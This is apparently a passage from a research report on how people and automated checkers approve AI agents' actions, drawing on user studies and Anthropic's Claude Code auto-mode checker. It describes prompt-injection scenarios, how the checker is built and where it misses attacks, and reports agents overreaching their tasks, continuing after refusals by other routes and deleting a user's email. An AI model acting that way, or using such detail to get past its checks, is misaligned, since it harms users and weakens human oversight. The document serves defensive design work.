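The step also has to involve information the user can judge. If the phone asks someone to copy "1937" from the prompt, they can do so correctly and still pay the attacker. Asking them to enter the account number from an invoice they received directly from the plumber would be more useful, because an altered number would not match.

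A simpler change is to move the buttons. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 laboratory study in which people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random positions. Moving the buttons interferes with the habit of tapping the same place, but people can still find "Pay" without reading the amount. It would also make the phone harder to use for people who rely on fixed button positions, such as those with poor eyesight.

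#### Delays

A delay keeps the approval button inactive for a short time, as Android Protected Confirmation does. This can prevent an accidental approval when a prompt appears just as the user is tapping something else.

None of the phone studies described here measured the effect of a delay, so its benefit for agent prompts is unknown. A delay may help less than making people use the text, because users can look away or simply wait for the button to light up. A three-second delay adds 15 seconds a day for someone who sees five prompts, but five minutes for someone who sees a hundred. It therefore makes more sense for rare, high-stakes actions than as a default for every prompt.

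#### Fewer prompts

Showing fewer prompts addresses the cause of habituation, and also gives people who weigh whether checking is worth the effort a better reason to do it. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permission warnings that carried no clear risk, because people learn from unnecessary warnings that all warnings are unimportant. In a 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third.

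Spacing prompts out may also help. In the phone experiment, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app, although this estimate was imprecise. If the effect is real, ten prompts in one session would lose more of their effect than the same ten spread over a fortnight. An agent can't always delay a prompt, because a payment to a plumber may be due that day, but it can avoid asking several minor questions just before an important one.

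With fewer prompts, more actions run without a check. For example, a rule that exempts saved payees from prompts lets through an unrequested 12-pound bill payment. A designer has to weigh these missed cases against the extra attention users give the remaining prompts, and no study described here measured both.

Asking once and remembering the answer also reduces prompts, but the first answer may not suit later situations. Wijesekera and colleagues found that about three-quarters of permission use happened when people had no visible sign that the app was running. Someone who lets a map app use their location during a journey has not necessarily agreed to let it do so overnight.

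*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes asking the user again only when the circumstances have changed. It describes a machine-learning model designed to detect such changes. The most useful clues were which app the user had open and whether the app requesting the data was visible. A rule that allows small payments to saved payees and requires confirmation for the rest works in a similar way. The rule could also require confirmation for any payment that isn't part of the user's current request.

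## What people do when an agent asks for approval

In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, unless a rule already allows the action. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace the prompts with an automatic check for many customers. Users approve 97% of the manual-mode prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users approve only 61% of these plans.

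### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone doesn't establish it, because it also depends on how many prompts deserve a refusal. Suppose an agent shows 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are for harmful actions. A careful user refuses those 10, plus 20 harmless ones that seem unnecessary. A careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the careful user stops all the harmful actions, while the careless user stops an average of 3% of them.

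The lower figure for plans shows that users don't approve everything Claude Code asks them to approve. However, people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design or remembering a requirement they forgot to mention. Rejecting a plan can improve the result, whereas refusing a routine command usually just delays the work. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 61% and 97%.

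The 97% also leaves out every action that users have stopped reviewing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any script, and a script can do nearly anything a command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

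A rule that lets an agent run Python looks narrow to someone who just wants to run one script, but it also covers other scripts. Phone users could make the same mistake with Android's setting for agents, which applies to a whole app.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a harmful request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command could not run, whatever the tester answered.

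Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic checker, a language model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both let 110 through.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, but testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of the failures need another explanation. Testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, or may not have thought that looking for danger was part of the job.

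Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw it. If the timing was not random, differences between testers may explain some of the decline. For instance, those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

The comparison may also overstate the checker's advantage. Anthropic published it while announcing that the checker would become the default for many customers, so it had an interest in showing a large advantage. The experimenters chose the dangerous commands, and a checker designed to block destructive commands may do especially well on obvious examples. The announcement also doesn't report how often the testers and the checker refused harmless commands in the experiment, so it's unclear whether the checker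 was better at recognising dangerous commands or just blocked more commands overall.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Someone asked to approve an £840 payment from their own account has a much stronger reason to read the prompt, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of bad payments that phone users would stop. The experiment also measured how people ordinarily respond to prompts, not how well they can review them. In its earlier article, Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the checker is "arguably a regression".

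Anthropic also examined sessions from people's own projects in May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker.

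This suggests that people also approve harmful actions when the consequences are real. But flagged sessions are not typical, and people who use the checker may do different kinds of work from those who don't. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from broad allow rules, which let the agent act without showing a prompt.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan's experiment from August 2026 is closer to what a phone assistant does. Yan recruited US adults through UserTesting, a service that pays people to try out products, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 participants. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions over a day that included sorting email in the morning, a trip to the airport and tidying up travel plans in the evening. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking the airport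 ride, and the other seven went beyond them. The simulation used no real money or accounts.

Participants used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automatic review, a model had decided in advance which actions clearly fitted the task. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With their own rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

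The automatic reviewer could not block anything by itself. A person decided on every overreach action under both per-action approval and automatic review. The difference was that under per-action approval, the person also had to answer eight prompts about harmless actions.

| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
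| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Average time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that participants' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every design, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do so by refusing everything.

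Fewer prompts brought no visible benefit here. People with automatic review answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, yet they approved slightly more overreach. A session of about 11 minutes may be too short for the number of prompts to matter.

#### Rules that postponed the decision

The 35 participants who wrote rules set one for each of four categories. Of these 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for every category. The rules therefore settled few decisions in advance. Of 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

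These approvals account for the whole shortfall. If the rule-writers had approved their prompts at the same 40% rate as the per-action group, about 95 overreach actions would have run instead of 148, and the two designs would have performed about equally.

One reason to choose "ask" is that the categories were broad. Spending money covered both the ride the user wanted and the travel insurance they had not requested, so "never" would have blocked both. But every action that involved private information was overreach, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. They could not know that "never" would block nothing they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" to both examples or "allow" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those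 cases.

#### What people approved

Approval varied greatly between actions.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Own rules, when the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add 12-dollar travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
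| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Most people would probably not object to the airport call, which seems helpful and costs nothing. It is overreach by Yan's definition because nobody asked for it, but approving it hardly shows inattention. Excluding that call, the per-action group refused 68% of the overreach. The other approvals are harder to interpret, because some people may have decided that the insurance was worth 12 dollars.

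Some approvals contradicted what people had said a few minutes earlier. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an example and had an "ask" rule then saw a prompt for a matching overreach action. Participants approved 24 of these prompts.

#### Why the rule-writers approved more

People who wrote rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. This could raise the approval rate for prompts, but it doesn't explain why more overreaching actions ran overall, because the overall figure also covers attempts that the "never" rules blocked.

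Recruitment might also have affected the result, because Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the gap between the own-rules and per-action approval groups was even larger, at 25.0 points. This estimate is less precise because only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

People who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risky cases, and so treated a prompt as a formality. Or writing rules may have made "ask" seem like the safe choice, although asking blocks nothing by itself. Yan's experiment can't test either idea, because the three designs differed in several ways at once. A researcher could separate the explanations by having everyone write rules and then showing them all the same prompts.

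Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. One design blocked a third less overreach, but a phone maker that asked customers only whether they felt in control would have missed this.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 14% of the dangerous commands, while Yan's per-action group refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, even though a dangerous command is a more obvious reason to refuse than an unwanted lounge pass.

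*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, in which 80 unpaid volunteers were asked to approve or deny an agent's requests in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. With an ordinary prompt, participants refused 45% of these.

| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action approval | Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt |
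|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 20 volunteers |
| Main job | Coding | Supervising an assistant | Reviewing an agent's requests |
| Requests they should refuse | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Content of the prompt | A command | The action in plain language | A short description of the action |
| Share of those requests refused | 13.6% | About 60% | 45% |

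The frequency of harmful requests probably matters. Yan's participants went at most a few minutes between unrequested actions, so they could soon learn that the assistant overstepped. Anthropic's testers might answer dozens of harmless prompts before the only dangerous one.

The overall approval rate also depends on the mix of requests, even if people's behaviour stays the same. Yan's per-action group approved about 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, for an overall rate of about 73%. If only one request in 1,000 had been overreaching, the same behaviour would have produced an overall rate of about 94%. In practice, people would probably also have become less watchful.

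Yan's participants and the coding testers also understood their jobs differently. Yan asked participants how they felt about an assistant that buys, posts or deletes things without being asked, then told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". This would have made them watch for such actions. The coding testers had other work to finish, which each prompt interrupted.

Finally, Yan's prompts were easier to understand. They described the action in plain words, such as "Read your private messages", whereas a person shown a command has to work out what it would do before judging it. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

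#### Giving people the missing facts

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of adding more information to approval prompts. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a user sees nothing wrong in an ordinary prompt. They compared four versions of the prompt, with 20 people for each.

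| Prompt | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

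The fourth version added a sentence above the buttons saying that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data. People made fewer mistakes with it than with the log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Adding facts in the earlier steps produced the larger improvement.

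Even so, participants with the best prompt approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. The sentence about the consequence did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the organised version. The best prompt also took twice as long to answer as the short one, which is acceptable for a payment to a new account but tiresome for every text message.

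These results support telling the plumber's customer that the account number came from an email, since that fact appears in an earlier step and not in the payment itself. They don't show how long people would keep reading such details, because each participant made only 12 decisions and knew the study was about reviewing requests.

People also notice problems more easily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified the fault when it made a check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and remained confident in the result. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem.

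A payment to the wrong account resembles the second case, because the transfer goes through and the phone reports success. The user may not learn of the mistake until the plumber complains a week later.

### What developers say they consider

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied why people made their decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

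Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. About two-thirds were less willing to grant a request that did not match the task. But an agent can still go beyond its task within the access it has been given. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too.

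In the survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Without that access, a phone agent could not carry out basic errands like the plumber request, which begins with a search of the mailbox. However, the respondents were answering as users of coding agents, which rarely need personal email, and they might decide differently about an assistant meant to handle it.

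Whether an action could be undone also mattered. Deletion made 69.2% of respondents less willing to grant permission. One interviewee relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts tell users whether and how they can undo an action.

Practitioners also monitored agents in different ways, and many used more than one. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected an agent when necessary, 52.3% checked its work at the end, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. Checking at the end works for code, because a developer can discard it before anyone uses it, but it is too late to stop a payment.

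In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may be less careful than they reported, because they were describing their own behaviour. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented.

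#### What an approval or a refusal means

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants, because people also approve out of fatigue or pressure to finish. The warning applies to Yan's suggestion that when a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could offer a rule that allows them. Yan would require the user to confirm the rule, which helps, but a tired user might confirm it as automatically as the earlier prompts.

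Refusals can be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If a phone user refuses a payment to a plumber, they may want the agent to find the correct account number, or they may not want to pay at all. A prompt could offer separate buttons for "Wrong details" and "Don't pay this bill", so the agent doesn't have to guess.

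### Watching an agent operate a screen

With screen automation, the user can watch the agent as well as answer its prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this kind of supervision on desktop websites. They built 16 sites, each with a different dark pattern (a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make). For example, one site had a box already ticked to share the user's data, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart.

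Each of 22 participants completed eight of 16 tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording of the agent and could pause it. The researchers counted letting the recording play on as approval and skipping the task as disagreement.

Ten of the 16 dark patterns succeeded less often when people supervised Operator than when people worked alone. Two succeeded more often, and four had no effect in either condition. But much of the improvement may have come from the agent. The researchers had already tested Operator by itself, and it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The results for those five give a better idea of what human supervision adds.

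| Dark pattern | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided with a person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Account registration that only seems necessary | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

About 11 people saw each pattern in each condition, so these percentages would change considerably if a few people had decided differently. Still, people supervising the agent clearly missed some manipulations. They could correct a ticked box if they saw it, but they often accepted registration as normal because many real sites require it.

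Participants noticed less of the page when they supervised an agent. They reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the site and realised that they might be too small. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and some struggled to follow its written plan and its actions at the same time.

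Participants paid more attention at clear stopping points. When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, they almost always examined the action. This supports having the agent stop before a purchase instead of relying on the user to notice a mistake in the live view. The stop would protect users less from mistakes that the final page doesn't show, such as passing over a cheaper product.

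Supervising an agent is probably harder on a phone than it was in the study. Participants knew they had to watch the agent, and their desktop screen had room to show its plan beside the website. A phone has less space, and its owner may be walking, talking or using another app while the agent works.

### What is missing for phones

The available studies of phone agents provide little evidence about how people approve actions. *UIAnchor* (2026) surveyed 71 smartphone users and had 24 evaluate an agent after a demonstration. Privacy was a major concern, and trust depended on whether the agent could recover from errors. In *See-Control* (2025), 17 of 25 questionnaire respondents were reluctant to use existing software agents in daily life. Both studies measured attitudes, which may be a poor guide to what the same people would approve during a busy day.

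*“Allow” to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) recorded how language models, rather than people, responded to permission pop-ups on Android. Cao and colleagues recorded people's answers to Android permission requests, but those requests came from ordinary apps rather than agents and concerned access to data.

To estimate how well phone prompts work, researchers would need to follow people who use an agent on their own phones, with their own money and contacts, long enough for the prompts to become routine. They would have to record how often a harmful action reaches a prompt, how many of those actions people refuse, and how many useful ones they refuse by mistake. None of the studies described here measured all three on a phone. Yan's experiment used the tasks most like real phone use, but more than a third of its actions were overreach, and a phone owner might go weeks between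 harmful prompts. Harmful actions were rarer in Anthropic's experiment, but its testers were reading commands and had no money at risk.

Researchers would also need a wider range of participants. Those in Tang and colleagues' study had an average age of 31, and the 71 people surveyed for *UIAnchor* were between 19 and 38. Older people, those with poor eyesight and those who use a phone in a second language may find the same prompt harder to judge. How a prompt is delivered could matter too, since someone may answer a spoken one while driving or tap a notification without opening the app. None of these experiments tested either kind.

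## Letting software answer in the user's place

If people approve many requests they should refuse, software could answer some prompts for them. The agent is the obvious candidate, since it already operates the phone and can tap "Allow" or "Deny" itself. A phone maker could instead predict the user's answer from past choices, have a second model check the agent's actions, or turn each request into rules that other software enforces.

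These methods rely on different information. For the payment to the plumber, a predictor would estimate whether this user normally approves such payments, while a checker would compare the payment with what the user asked for. A rule might allow one payment during the errand and block a second, whatever reason the agent gave.

### The agent itself

An agent that operates apps through the screen will sometimes encounter a permission request. *“Allow” to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* tested how four models respond. The researchers took 67 tasks from AndroidLab, a collection of tests for Android agents, covering the Clock, Calendar, Contacts, Zoom and PiMusic apps. At the third step of each task, they replaced the screen with an imitation of an Android permission pop-up. The agent received a screenshot and the text on the screen, so it could read which app was requesting which permission,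 and why.

The pop-ups had four levels of need:

- Necessary: Clock asks to send notifications, without which an alarm would never go off.
- Slightly useful: Contacts asks for the calendar so that it can show birthdays.
- Irrelevant: Clock asks for the user's contacts so that they can share alarms with friends.
- Excessive: Clock asks for the microphone so that the user can stop an alarm by voice.

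The researchers expected the agent to allow only necessary requests, and to refuse the others or leave them to the user. Three outside experts judged the 24 pop-ups without seeing the models' answers. The average agreement between pairs of experts on whether the agent should allow a request was 95.8%. The one disputed case was a request by Contacts for access to the phone when the user only wanted to look somebody up.

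Each model did every task once at each level, for a total of 1,072 trials. The researchers then repeated the test with two additions to the agent's instructions. One was a short reminder to consider whether the task required the permission. The other was a structured instruction to identify the task and the permission, judge whether the permission was "strictly necessary", and tap "Deny" if it was not.

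| Model | No added instruction: necessary / unnecessary requests granted | Short reminder: necessary / unnecessary | Structured instruction: necessary / unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0.0% |

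Without added instructions, the models granted between a quarter and two-thirds of the unnecessary requests. The more cautious models also failed to grant many necessary ones. The structured instruction almost ended the unnecessary grants, but it made every model much less useful. Its wording may be partly responsible, because an agent can set an alarm without permission to send notifications, even though the alarm will then be useless. The short reminder worked much better for Gemini and Qwen, which still granted more than nine in ten necessary requests.

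The models' answers also depended heavily on which app appeared to be asking. During a Calendar task, the models granted 26 of 32 requests from Calendar, but none of the 32 when the researchers changed only the requesting app's name to PiMusic. During a music task, they granted 9 of 32 requests from Calendar and 12 of 32 from PiMusic, so they did not generally prefer built-in apps.

Refusing a music player that interrupts a calendar task is reasonable, but another comparison is more worrying. The researchers had Calendar ask for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. Across the four models, agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and 43 of 56 during a Calendar task. They apparently gave more weight to an app's connection to the task than to whether its stated reason made sense. An agent could make the same mistake with the plumber's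 invoice, approving a payment because paying is part of the errand, without considering the account number.

The study used one agent framework, five apps and artificial pop-ups, and several of its comparisons had only eight trials per model. It counted pressing "Back" or tapping the wrong place as not granting a request, so a low grant rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected the problem. The experts' labels can't represent every user, since some people would grant microphone access to be able to stop alarms by voice.

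Gemini's screen automation should not face this choice, because Android keeps its permission dialogs off the agent's virtual display. An agent that uses the accessibility service might face it. The results also matter for the design of other prompts, because they show that an agent trying to finish a task is a poor judge of what the task requires. The researchers suggest separating the job of carrying out a task from the job of judging what it requires, but they did not test a system that does so.

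### Predicting the user's answer

A predictor estimates the answer the user would have given. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one from a survey of 205 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with various tools. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for now and have the assistant ask again next time.

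The predictor combines two methods. A language model receives the person's past decisions, along with their age, education and attitudes to AI and privacy, and predicts the next decision. A second program looks for people who have made similar choices and suggests what they would do, much as a shop recommends products. The language model receives these suggestions only when the second program is fairly confident in them.

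The combined predictor matched 85.1% of participants' decisions. When it answered only the requests it was highly confident about, it matched 94.4% of decisions, but it answered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide on the rest.

Without any past decisions from the user, the predictor was 66.9% accurate. Always predicting "share" would have scored slightly higher, because about 69% of the decisions in the test data were "always share", but it would never have protected anyone's data. Decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised the predictor's accuracy to 77.7%. With the full history, it still predicted a grant for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

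The test was also easier than real use because Wu and colleagues left out every answer in which the person wanted the assistant to ask again. These made up more than half of the answers about data that the task needed. They are probably harder to predict, because people choose "ask again" when their answer depends on the circumstances. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of users and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth.

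#### Android permission requests

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues tested language models on ordinary Android permissions, such as access to the camera, contacts and location. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people in the United States and Britain, each of whom also wrote a short privacy statement. One person wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", while others listed conditions for sharing their location.

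Six models answered the same requests without seeing any privacy statement, and they agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the requests. But people often disagree with the majority, so the researchers gave two of the models each participant's statement and compared the models' answers with that person's own. The statements raised agreement with individuals only slightly, from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for Mistral.

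Individual results varied widely around these averages. The privacy statement raised agreement by about 55 percentage points for one participant and lowered it by 33 for another. Among the participants whose results changed most, Groschupp and colleagues found that the statements helped those with strong and consistent views. Some of those whose agreement fell had described themselves as cautious but then approved most requests, or the reverse.

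#### Copying a choice or protecting the user

A predictor that perfectly copies a user's decisions also copies the user's mistakes. Suppose a user receives 100 requests and would refuse ten of them after reading them properly, but in practice approves six of those ten along with the 90 good ones. Measured against the user's actual decisions, a predictor that approves the same 96 requests is 100% accurate. A checker that stops all ten bad requests and approves the rest is only 94% accurate, even though it protects the user better.

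This happened to some extent in the Android study. In six situations, an app asked for something with no apparent benefit to the user or no connection to what they were doing. Participants refused only 55% of these requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six without seeing any privacy statement, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Adding privacy statements made Mistral less safe in these situations. The share of decisions in which it allowed a request that the participant had refused rose from 4.4% to 8.8%.

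People don't always stand by their first answers. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of their personalised model's decisions, along with its reasons. Participants sided with the model 60% of the time when it had refused a request they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it had been more permissive than they were. People seem more willing to accept a correction towards caution. However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants sided with the model because it was right or because its explanation was persuasive.

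They also tested a cautious setting in which GPT-4o granted a request only with 100% confidence and left uncertain cases to the user. It answered 64% of the requests and never allowed anything the participant had refused, but in 30% of its answers it refused something the participant had allowed. The researchers chose and tested this setting on the same data, so it may do worse on new requests. The setting also depends on the model's confidence being meaningful. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more participants agreed with its decision, but GPT-4.1 did not, and the necessary figures were not available for GPT-5.

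Both studies concern access to data, and neither tested a payment or a message. A user's past choices are especially weak protection for the plumber's payment, because someone who has approved 20 tradesmen's invoices would probably approve the 21st, even if it had an attacker's account number on it. Groschupp and colleagues also assumed that apps do not try to manipulate the model that answers for the user, so their results don't show how well it would resist a poisoned email.

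### A separate checker

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used example of a second model that reviews an agent's actions. Anthropic's current documentation and Anthropic's earlier engineering article describe how it works:

1. When the agent retrieves a file or web page, a separate program scans the content for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the content.
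2. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule produces a prompt, and most "allow" rules let it run. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.
3. Claude Code lets most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead without a check.
4. Most other actions go to the checker, which receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its calls.
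5. In the design that Anthropic described, the checker first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it examines the action again and reasons through the case before deciding.
6. If the checker blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

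By default, the checker blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and deleting things the agent did not create and the user did not name. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming both the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous. General permission to delete files, for example, would not cover a folder the user never mentioned.

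The user can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push" (don't upload the code), the checker treats this as a reason to block the upload. But the checker rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction if the program shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue blamed this kind of shortening when OpenClaw deleted her email. Anthropic therefore recommends a "deny" rule when the user needs a guarantee that an action will be blocked.

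#### What the checker cannot see

Withholding the agent's explanations from the checker stops the agent from using them to win approval for an action. Most hostile text arrives in the results of tool calls, so withholding those keeps it from the checker too. When Anthropic's engineers gave the checker both the explanations and the results, it did worse on their test of overreaching actions. When they withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the checker missed fewer harmful actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

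The drawback is that the checker can't trace where the agent found its information. For the plumber's payment, it would receive the user's request to pay an invoice and the agent's call to send 84 pounds to a particular account. It would not receive the email, so it could not determine whether the agent had copied the account number correctly, invented it or taken it from a planted instruction. It could still stop the payment because the user never named the account, but on that basis it would stop genuine payments too.

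A phone could reduce this problem by giving the checker a few facts from records the agent cannot edit, such as "new payee" and "account number came from an email". Claude Code already lets other software attach notes to a tool's results for the checker to read. The phone's notes would have to leave out the email's text, or they would expose the checker to the hostile instructions in it.

#### How much it misses

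Anthropic measured the checker's errors on three sets of actions. The table compares the quick check alone with the full process.

| Actions | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

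The second stage removes most of the unnecessary interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since changed the checker, which now uses a newer model by default.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed changes as permission to overwrite shared work. A checker on a phone could take "sort out the plumber" as permission to pay a bill that the user only wanted to query.

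Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and others Apollo had kept back. Among those Apollo had kept back, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

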